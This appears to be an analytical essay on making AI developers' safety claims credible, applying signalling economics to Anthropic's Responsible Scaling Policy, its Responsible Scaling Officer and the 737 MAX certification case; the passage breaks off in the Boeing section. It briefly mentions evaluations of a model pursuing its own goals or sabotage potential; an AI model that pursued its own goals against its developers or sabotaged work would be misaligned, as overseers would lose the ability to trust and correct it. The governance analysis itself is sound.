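# Internal mechanisms that could make AI developers' safety attestations credible

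## What makes a developer's claim about its own AI system believable

A safety attestation is an AI developer's formal statement that its own system meets a stated standard, such as being safe to release or fit to hold authority. The most important attestations come from frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. They publish these statements in system cards, the technical documents released with new models, and in reports on the severe risks their models pose. If a developer has a safety framework, a set of published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding how to respond, its attestation often amounts to saying that it followed its rules and the model passed.

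When a developer attests that its own AI system is safe, it has chosen the tests, run them, and interpreted the results, and it will earn revenue if the conclusion is favourable. It wants people to believe that conclusion whether or not it is true. The attestation may still be true, but on its own it is weak evidence that the system is safe.

An AI developer vouching for its own system is in much the same position as a used-car dealer, a borrower or a job applicant, and economists have worked on their problem since about 1970. Their answer, roughly, is that an interested party's statement is evidence when a false statement would hurt that party more than a true one. A company can try to bring this about by giving a safety officer the power to block a release, making executives certify claims under their own names, protecting employees who contradict the official account, promising outside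 review before anyone knows the result, or putting money at stake. All of these burden the company, and it is most tempted to weaken them under race pressure, when a rival may release first.

### Facts, judgements and promises

Suppose a developer announces that it has tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, that the remaining risk is acceptable, and that it will withdraw the model if later evidence changes that assessment. The first is a factual claim about testing, the second is a judgement about risk, and the third is a promise about future conduct. A sceptic would want different evidence for each.

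The claim about tests is the easiest to check, because someone with access to the logs could find out whether the company ran them. The usual danger is omission. A developer can report truthfully on ten tests and leave out an eleventh, or give auditors a safer model than the one it sells. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage uses swapping models as an example of a false claim that insiders should have a reason to report. Brundage also cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show that such claims are hard to verify even for cars, a far narrower technology.

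Two honest people can read the same results and disagree about whether a risk is acceptable, because one tolerates more uncertainty than the other. Logs cannot settle that disagreement, but an outsider can still check who made the judgement, what evidence that person saw, and whether the company set its threshold before the results came in.

A promise is not yet true or false at all. Its worth depends on what the company will want when the time comes to keep it, and on who will be running the company by then. (AI companies have not kept all of theirs.)

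According to Brundage, outsiders would need high confidence that the developer will not accidentally cause a catastrophe, enable someone else to cause one, or let thieves steal its technology and cause one. They would also need to be confident that its statements about risk evaluations and about how people use its technology are accurate and complete, that it has no plan to harm others, and that any change of plan would become visible early enough for someone to act. Writing before the 2024 US election, Brundage judged that no pre-deployment testing in the industry had come close to meeting this standard.

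### Why fitness to hold authority is the hardest claim to check

A company might say that its system is fit to run code on live servers, move money or approve other people's work, all without a human confirming each step. That claim depends on facts about tests, a judgement about risk, and a forecast of how the system will behave in situations the tests didn't cover. The forecast is the part that outsiders have trouble checking.

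Researchers distinguish a system's capabilities, what it can do, from its propensities, what it tends to do. One demonstration is enough to prove a capability, but no number of demonstrations can prove that a bad propensity is absent, since the system may not have met the circumstances that bring it out. Patell and Guest (2026) run into this difficulty in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option they consider is to guarantee that American systems would refuse to help, but they find several obstacles. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. Anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can easily undo its training to refuse, so evidence about the original model is of little use in judging a modified copy. The rivals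 would also have to believe that no undisclosed system exists.

Customers and regulators face a milder version of the same problem when dealing with a company. Even without tampering, the model that the developer tested may differ from the product people use. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* gives a recent example. In its system card for Claude Fable, published on June 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the model's performance would silently degrade when a classifier (a separate program that sorts requests) detected someone using it for frontier AI development. Even an honest test of the model alone would therefore not have described what those users received, although this was not a false attestation, since Anthropic disclosed it. Forethought concludes that developers should offer guarantees about the running system as well as about the goals of training.

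Patell and Guest argue that evidence about how a state behaves while others constrain it may not apply once it is far stronger than everyone else, which they call the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the state's aims may change as it gains power. Their argument is about governments, but it applies fairly easily to an AI system that behaved well in trials where it controlled nothing.

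Brundage argues that disclosing the information needed to prove a system benign may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. Inspections of chemical factories and nuclear weapons sites handle a similar problem with rules that protect the owners' secrets. For AI, Brundage suggests neutral auditors who could vouch for a claim without revealing all the evidence behind it. An earlier paper Brundage worked on tied trustworthy AI development to other people's ability to verify a developer's claims, but the later essay allows that full verification may sometimes be too high a bar. In that case, a developer can still signal that it is trustworthy by doing something an untrustworthy developer would be unlikely to do.

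### When talk is enough, and when it isn't

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff, whether it is true or false. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can still have value.

Their example is a firm, Rayco, that must place a worker, Sally, in a demanding job or an easy one. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be bored in the easy job when able and miserable in the demanding one when less able, Rayco can just ask her. She has no reason to lie, because the wrong job would hurt her too. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and nobody monitors performance closely, so Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will say she is able either way, and Rayco will learn nothing from her answer.

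An AI developer's safety claims deserve some weight because its staff don't want a catastrophe. But the company would collect the revenue from an early release, while the public would bear much of the harm if the release went badly. A developer with doubts about its model can therefore still want everyone to think it is safe.

Farrell and Rabin also describe cases in between, following an earlier model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. If Sally wants Rayco to overestimate her only slightly, an exact claim is not credible, because she would exaggerate slightly. A claim that places her in one of a few broad categories can be credible, because claiming the next category up may be a bigger exaggeration than she wants. For AI, this is a modest argument for attesting to broad risk levels rather than precise scores.

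Penalizing lies is only a partial remedy. In economist Navin Kartik's model of speakers who are penalized for misrepresentation, nearly all of them inflate their claims. However heavy the penalty, some speakers of differing quality still make the same top claims. If developers place every new model in the lowest risk category, readers should therefore be slow to conclude that all of them belong there.

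Careful companies suffer when their safety claims aren't believed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper for that year's economics prize, sets out George Akerlof's account of markets in which buyers cannot see quality. If half the products are good and worth 100 to a buyer, and half are poor and worth 60, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 80. If the sellers of good products need at least 90, they leave, and only the poor products remain. A developer that spends heavily on safety and can't prove it is in the same position as those sellers. Brundage also expects developers to cut corners more often if they can't tell whether their rivals are taking precautions.

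### The separating condition

Akerlof's sellers of good products could stay in the market if they did something that sellers of poor products would not copy. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) works out when this is possible, using education as the example. One group of workers has a productivity of 1 and another has a productivity of 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Reaching a level of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers only *y*/2. For simplicity, Spence assumes that education doesn't make anyone more productive.

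Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − *y*\* and won't study if that is less than 1, so *y*\* has to be above 1. A more productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2 and will study if that is more than 1, so *y*\* has to be below 2. If *y*\* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers study, which confirms the employers' belief about education.

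Everything rests on the difference in cost. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and a diploma would reveal nothing. Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, later put the condition in general form: the required level of the signal must lie between the gain divided by one group's unit cost and the gain divided by the other's. For a developer that wants outsiders to believe its attestation, the condition comes to this:

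cost to an honest developer < gain from being believed < cost to a dishonest developer

In a hypothetical example, a developer can accept a safety delay before releasing a model, during which outside testers examine it. If the developer is believed when it says the model is safe, it gains sales and regulatory permissions worth 100. The delay costs a developer with a safe model 40 in lost time, so it comes out 60 ahead by accepting. A developer with an unsafe model will probably have to rebuild or abandon it once the testers find the fault, which costs 150. It would lose 50 by accepting, so it refuses. Anyone who sees a developer accept the delay can therefore infer that its model is safe.

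Then a rival gets close, and customers are about to sign long contracts with whichever company they trust first. The gain from being believed rises to 200. The safe developer still accepts the delay and comes out 160 ahead. But the unsafe developer now accepts it too, because it comes out 50 ahead even after the cost of its repairs or its failure. The delay still looks responsible, but it no longer distinguishes safe developers from unsafe ones. Once outsiders realize this, they stop rewarding it, and the safe developer loses the 40 it spent on the delay.

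A close rival can also break the signal by making delay too expensive for safe developers. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a frontier model earns its margin in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay shortens that period. Suppose this adds 80 to every developer's cost of delay. With the gain back at 100, delay costs the safe developer 120 and the unsafe one 230, so neither delays. Outsiders who took a quick release as proof of a bad model would then be wrong about the safe developer.

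| Situation | Gain from being believed | Cost of delay if the model is safe | Cost of delay if it is unsafe | Who accepts the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | 100 | 40 | 150 | Only the safe developer |
| Rival raises the gain | 200 | 40 | 150 | Both |
| Rival makes waiting dearer | 100 | 120 | 230 | Neither |
| Gain of 200, delay half as long again | 200 | 60 | 225 | Only the safe developer |

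The last row assumes that costs grow in step with the length of the delay. If so, a longer delay restores the signal's credibility, and the race alone does not destroy it. The signal fails if the delay is fixed or the company can shorten it, because the race calls for a longer delay just when everyone inside the company wants a shorter one.

AI developers have more reason to protect their reputations than the people in Spence's model, who enter a market too rarely to build one. Spence notes that signalling costs serve as a substitute for the reputation that more prominent players have. Frontier developers are few and release models repeatedly, so a lie that comes to light should hurt their later claims. Whether this deters lying depends on the chance of exposure. If exposure would cost a company 1,000 and the chance of exposure is one in ten, a false claim costs it 100 on average, which will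 not deter it when the gain is 200. If the chance rises to three in ten, the average cost is 300, which will deter it. Giving outsiders more access to the evidence can therefore deter false claims as effectively as a larger penalty.

### Four ways to make a signal costly

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied this reasoning to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time and left that November. The brief is mainly about governments trying to read one another's intentions, though one case study covers companies that release language models. Its four signaling mechanisms come from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which sorts signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards.

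| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | An example for AI from the CSET brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only on breaking its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, perhaps repeatedly | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
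| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can earn some of it back | Investment in more interpretable models |

CSET's general definition of a costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender loses something if it backs down. Strictly, that describes tying hands, not sunk costs. A company that has built a testing laboratory, for example, has spent the money whether it later behaves well or badly. The distinction matters a good deal for attestations because sunk costs can reveal what kind of company is speaking but don't change its incentives when it makes its next decision.

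Patell and Guest take this point furthest, arguing that when the prize is enormous, an aggressive state will accept any sunk or installment cost that a restrained one would, and then exploit its advantage anyway. It may even be more willing to accept the cost, because it gains more from being left alone in the meantime. This is the worked example with the gain raised above every fixed cost. They think tied hands work a little better, but a public promise binds a state because breaking it would anger an audience, and a state that has become powerful enough may stop caring. They have more hope for reducible costs, such as assets in escrow that the state recovers by keeping its word. A company's equivalent would be a bond, and whether it worked would depend on its size. Most AI companies stand to gain less than world dominance, so this pessimism shouldn't fully apply to them.

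Quek points out that a sender may stop incurring installment costs, so it needs some way of tying its hands to make its promise to incur them believable. A developer that announces a permanent programme of outside testing has this problem unless something prevents it from cancelling the programme later.

In Quek's experiments on how people read costly signals, sunk, installment and tied-hands costs raised credibility only when they were high, while reducible costs raised it even when they were low. In a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, reported in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that tying hands and sinking costs both changed assessments of a leader's resolve. These studies come from international politics, and they measure whether a signal persuades. Because a signal can persuade people of something false,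 the results don't prove that the companies sending costly signals are the honest ones.

### The first Claude

CSET cites Anthropic as a company that sent a costly signal well. Anthropic had an early version of its Claude chatbot in 2022 but did not release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude followed in March 2023. CSET argues that by waiting until another company had released a comparable product, Anthropic gave up revenue to show that it would not join in frantic corner-cutting. CSET classes the forgone revenue as an installment cost because Anthropic could not earn it back.

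Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the same explanation on a podcast in February 2026. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he feared that an early release would push other companies to launch their own models without proper safety checks. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* adds that he thought the world had probably gained a few months, and that the choice lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

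All of that may be true, but an outsider in 2022 saw a company without a product on the market. A company whose chatbot wasn't ready would have looked the same, and could have told the same story afterwards. The delay fails the separating condition because waiting costs a developer with a finished model a lot of revenue and a developer with nothing to sell almost none. An impostor can therefore send this signal more cheaply than an honest company can. The delay alone also didn't put the model through any test that an unsafe model would have failed.

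CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional and that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, suggests asking how hard it would be for an AI developer to send a given signal without doing what the signal stands for. An unexplained absence from the market is among the easiest signals to fake. Rosenstock also points out that signals that are easy to send require no real change in behaviour, while harder ones may be incompatible with staying competitive.

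If an outside body had used the model in 2022 and recorded that it worked, its readiness would not have been in doubt, and the lost revenue would have been some evidence of restraint. Anthropic's next famous act of restraint came closer to this. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release broadly because of its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic first gave access to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defences. Those partners could see that the model existed and what it could do, so nobody had to take the company's word for it. Anthropic may not have withheld the model purely from caution, since a restricted launch can also be good business.

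### Four questions for any device

The arithmetic and the Claude episode suggest what to look for when a company offers some internal arrangement as a reason to believe it.

1. Who can say no? The delay in the worked example separates safe developers from unsafe ones only because a bad result stops the release or forces a repair. If the reviewer can only advise, the unsafe developer sits through the review, ignores it and pays almost nothing.

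2. Who can see the evidence? In 2022 almost nobody outside Anthropic could have said whether Claude was ready. Access also sets the chance that a lie comes to light, and a heavy penalty does little if that chance is close to zero.

3. What does a false claim cost, and who pays? A fine that falls on shareholders years later may weigh very little with the executive who signs today. The cost also has to exceed the gain from being believed as it stands during a race, which may be double what it was when the company designed the penalty.

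4. Who can change the rule? A company that ties its hands and keeps the key has made a promise about future conduct, with all the weakness of such promises. The moment to watch is when a rival is close, because that is when the rule needs to become stricter and when the people able to loosen it have most to gain from doing so.

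## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the pause commitment

Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework when it issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have followed. The policy put an Anthropic executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying it out. It also contained what many readers took for a binding promise to stop if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026 but still has a Responsible Scaling Officer.

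### The officer and the rulebook

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, held the post first. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024, when the second version of the policy expanded the officer's duties.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, and ensures that safety work has enough resources. The officer also handles reports of noncompliance, interprets the policy where its wording is unclear, and proposes changes to it. Most of this is ordinary compliance work. Only the approval duty is sign-off authority, the power to stop a model from being developed or deployed by withholding a required permission. But the officer's powers to interpret the policy and propose changes to it affect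 how often that authority has to be used.

Anthropic put nine versions of the policy into force in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Creates the officer and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Expands the officer's duties, stops asking the board to approve tests in advance, widens an exception to the pause |
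| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the threshold for AI research ability into two levels |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Exempts sophisticated insiders from the threats that current security must withstand |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pause, adds Risk Reports and a list of public safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies that Anthropic may still pause when no rule requires it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
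| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated research, restricts who sees full Risk Reports |

### How a Risk Report gets approved

The officer's signature now matters most on the Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the catastrophic risks its models pose. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

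Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft report. Other staff then criticise it, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and what Anthropic will do about developing or deploying the models. After approving the report, they promptly send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, together with their decision and the internal criticism.

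The best feature of this procedure is that criticism accompanies the report. If a specialist thinks the tests were too weak, Amodei and the officer can overrule the objection, but the directors should still get to read it. At least 200 employees also receive the full text. A drawback is that the directors read the report and the criticism after the decision.

The procedure also doesn't apply to every model Anthropic launches. Between reports, the company must publish a risk analysis for any new public model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The policy doesn't set out a comparable sequence of drafting, criticism and approval for that analysis, so the main check on such a launch is the officer's general duty to approve.

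When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Stokel-Walker asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, replied that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is clearer on this than the share prospectus, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily decide.

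### When the board and the Trust must agree

The one exception applies when Anthropic relies on a marginal risk argument. For example, it might conclude that AI systems in general have made a biological attack dangerously likely, but that its next model would add little because rivals already sell models that are just as capable. If Anthropic relies on such an argument even partly, its Risk Report must compare its rivals' capabilities and safeguards with its own, explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of going ahead, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must each approve the report, in addition to Amodei and the officer.

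Anthropic sensibly applies the extra check to arguments that cite what competitors are doing. Every company in a race can make this argument, so it is the one most likely to lead them all further than any would have gone alone.

The Trust is also a better judge of that argument than the executives, because its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust elects and removes a majority of the board, which is four of seven directors by Stokel-Walker's count. But its independence is limited. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier calls the arrangement a gamble on the character of a few individuals. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic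 Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

A trustee who might later want an executive job at Anthropic also has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reported that the company made Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer in August 2026. He had earlier been a trustee of the Trust, as Anthropic announced when he joined it. His move does not prove anything about how he voted as a trustee.

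A more practical weakness is that the officer interprets the policy, and so has a large say in whether a marginal risk argument played a major role in a decision. That determines whether the officer's own decision goes to the board and the Trust for approval. The question does not arise if a report finds the risk low in absolute terms. Anthropic's August 2026 report reached that conclusion about the risks from automated research, and an outside reviewer agreed. But the extra approval gives a company in a close race one more reason to call the risk low.

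### Three days late

In its running log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it broke its own rules during the first year:

- It finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tasks in its tests of autonomy without first updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- In some tests, it left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer.
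- In one domain, it did not design its tests to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold buffer in scale between the model and the danger point.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

Anthropic published this list of four lapses voluntarily in October 2024, and it is probably accurate. But it is weak evidence that nothing worse happened, because a company hiding a more serious lapse could have published the same list. Admitting to being three days late does a company almost no harm and may even make it look scrupulous.

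The admission about testing techniques is stronger evidence of honesty, because a company that cared only about being believed would have left it out. A model that gets only one try may look less capable than it is, so the admission gives outsiders a specific reason to doubt a reassuring result that Anthropic had already relied on.

Anthropic extended the deadline from three months to six, arguing that rushing the tests would make them worse. It also clarified the wording about placeholder tasks and dropped the sixfold buffer, which it said nobody yet knew how to measure. Each change is defensible, but in three of the four cases Anthropic changed a rule after breaking it.

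Two years later, Anthropic made a much more damaging admission in its share prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive drafts. In the October draft, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own research until afterwards. In November, it added that this had already happened. The admission casts doubt on whether Anthropic can tell when it has crossed its own most important threshold, and misleading statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits.

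### The February 2026 rewrite

Under the original policy, Anthropic defined levels of AI capability and matched each one to a set of safeguards. If a model was about to reach the next level and that level's safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause. Outsiders could therefore infer that by releasing a model, Anthropic was also attesting that the matching safeguards were in place.

Version 3.0 replaced this with three kinds of statement. The first consists of plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. The second consists of recommendations for the industry, which describe what every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The third, in Appendix A, consists of promises that depend on competitors.

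The gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations is widest for AI that can automate research. It recommends that developers of such AI make a strong argument that even a hostile state could not steal their models and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of critical development work, systematically test its models' tendencies, and improve its internal attacks on its own safeguards. It also promises at least one outside review of its reports on this work. These steps may be useful, but Anthropic could complete all of them and still fall short of the standard it recommends.

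Some of the plans appear as dated goals in a public roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by completing an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic set that goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. It also says the goals are not hard commitments.

Appendix A comes closest to the old pause. It uses the term "highly capable" for models that cross the automated research threshold.

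| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed the rivals' overall safety | Yes, until it catches up |
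| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless, or reveals too little for anyone to tell | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing | No |

The last row covers whatever the other three leave out, and is not in the appendix. It looks a lot like the race that frontier developers are in. Even the two promises to delay depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies' secrets, and Anthropic decides when it has enough.

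### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If careful developers stop, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace of development, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

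In terms of the delay example in the previous section, Anthropic is saying that its rival is so close that even an honest company would lose too much by waiting. If so, outsiders can infer little about Anthropic's honesty from its dropping the promise. But a release during a close race now implies only that Anthropic thought going ahead was better than standing aside, whereas under the old policy a release implied that the safeguards were adequate.

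Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger enormous costs or a pause. On February 10, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the rewrite replaced that threshold with a higher one and removed the requirement for the written case.

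The episode is better evidence against the old rule than against Anthropic's motives, because the rule let the people who would bear the consequences of a "yes" decide a question with no clear answer. Suspicious readers will notice that Anthropic changed the requirement just before it would have had to meet it, but the company had already published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage before the rule required one.

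### Was the pause ever binding?

Critics of the rewrite said that Anthropic had broken a meaningful promise. One recalled employees explaining more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Another argued that people had relied on the commitment, some when choosing their careers.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, replied that he had always expected the first version to change fundamentally, as new projects do. He had written about such commitments mainly as a route to regulation, and had discussed escape clauses in case less careful rivals pulled ahead. He guessed the complaints were partly true, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. The critics answered that if the pause had always depended on other companies, the policy could easily have said so.

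Anthropic partly disclosed in a footnote that its pause commitment was conditional, and Williams and Freund trace how that footnote changed. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor heading for imminent global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Readers of the first version therefore had good reason to think the pause was close to unconditional, but careful readers of the second should have known it was not. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct the widespread impression that the pause was binding.

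The critics also argued that a company that can rewrite a commitment at any time has not committed itself to much, and this point matters more than the argument over the footnote. Karnofsky's defence rather supports it. If the policy was likely to change beyond recognition, it described what Anthropic intended in 2023, and outsiders should have given it about as much weight as any company's current intentions.

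Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, because they thought it made the release of unacceptably dangerous models more likely. Breaking the pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, whereas a report that admits high risk and justifies the release anyway would draw less. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reporting.

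They came to accept dropping the promise after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, but it would have fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but it would then have been tempted to describe every added risk as small. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise and explain why, partly because they had never thought it was likely to pause, and partly because it had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

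This kind of honesty is valuable to outsiders, but the same reasoning holds the company to a low standard. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. Requiring board approval would have been far less of a burden than a pause, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't promise it.

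### The threshold arrives

On November 10, 2026, nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met the automated research threshold, which the old policy had treated as the most dangerous point. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models. The threshold concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is at least plausibly caused in large part by AI's own contribution to research. If capabilities would normally grow ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean growth of about 81-fold.

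The timing of that declaration is open to question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by July. That same month, version 3.4 narrowed the definition so that the threshold would no longer count as met if AI was merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stayed level. Anthropic said the idea had proved hard to pin down, which is believable, and the change may not have affected the result. But the officer helps both propose the threshold's definition and apply it, so outsiders can't easily rule out that Anthropic changed the definition for convenience.

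Still, Anthropic did make the declaration, and it based it on forecasts when it could have waited for firmer data. This fits the argument about incentives, since a "yes" no longer meant an automatic pause and the company had less reason to avoid saying it. But a "yes" also has less effect now. Neither of Appendix A's promises to delay clearly applies, because Anthropic has strong competitors and little way of proving that all of them are careful.

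On November 30, Anthropic suspended the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei announced the pause in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he presented the company's new measures as voluntary and still called halting AI development infeasible and undesirable. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as showing that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

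This pause is stronger evidence of restraint than the promise was, because Anthropic had been publicly traded for less than two weeks and its rivals could still sell new models while it held back. But a pause on general release doesn't by itself stop a company from using new models internally to speed up its research, which Mowshowitz identifies as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Amodei also started the pause voluntarily, so he can presumably end it when he chooses.

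### Could the officer refuse?

A Risk Report needs approval from both Amodei and the officer, which suggests that either can block it. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. It also does not specify who appoints the officer, how long the officer serves, or who can dismiss an officer who withholds approval.

A co-founder has some protection that a hired compliance manager would lack. McCandlish and Kaplan are among the seven founders whose jointly owned company controls most general shareholder votes, and Amodei could not quietly push either of them aside. A determined officer could almost certainly make trouble.

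It is harder to know whether the officer would want to refuse. A founder's shares make delay personally expensive. For illustration, if a company were worth $500 billion, a three-month delay reduced its value by 2%, and the officer owned 1% of it, refusing would cost the officer $100 million. Shares also give the officer a reason to fear a disaster, which could destroy the company. But the officer's financial loss is limited to the value of the stake, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit. Anthropic's founders probably care about much more than money, but an outsider can't tell that from a signature.

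The officer is not publicly known to have refused anything the chief executive wanted. This may be because the officer fixes problems before they reach a formal decision, or because the two founders tend to agree. Anthropic could help outsiders tell which by publishing the officer's reasons, including any doubts, separately from the chief executive's. For now, the officer's approval adds little to the chief executive's word, and it adds least when competition between developers is close, because both then have the most to lose from waiting.

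An officer under pressure can also join Amodei in proposing a change to the policy, which is easier than refusing. The board must consult the Trust about the change but doesn't need its consent. So although the Trust can veto a Risk Report that relies heavily on a marginal risk argument, it can't directly veto an amendment that removes this power. It could try to resist through the directors it elects, if they agreed and there was time. Giving the Trust a vote on amendments would close the gap. So would a six-month wait before any loosening took effect, because changing the policy would then not help an executive who wants to release a model this month.

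## Boeing's in-house certifiers and the 737 MAX

Some employees of American aircraft makers sign on behalf of the government, which ought to make their signatures more credible than that of Anthropic's officer, who signs only for Anthropic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, must approve each new aircraft design before airlines can use it, and someone must then certify each finished plane as fit to fly. The FAA has too few engineers to do all of this itself, so it has delegated part of the work for more than 50 years.

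The FAA's current programme for delegating certification work is called Organization Designation Authorization. The FAA authorizes a whole company, which forms a unit of its own employees to inspect and test products and confirm on the agency's behalf that they meet the rules. The FAA should keep the riskiest questions for itself, and it remains responsible for the final certificate. Boeing had about 1,500 of these in-house certifiers around the time of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

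### Who appoints, pays and removes them

The fullest account of the case is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it and it reads like a prosecution, but they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records and quote Boeing's emails at length.

Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers. Many worked for manufacturers, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The FAA created the current programme in 2005 and fully introduced it in 2009. Boeing then paid and supervised the certifiers and appointed them with little FAA involvement. Boeing managers and advisers also stood between the certifiers and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the agency had to answer. One engineer who had served under both systems told *The Seattle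 Times* that certifiers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check "is no longer there."

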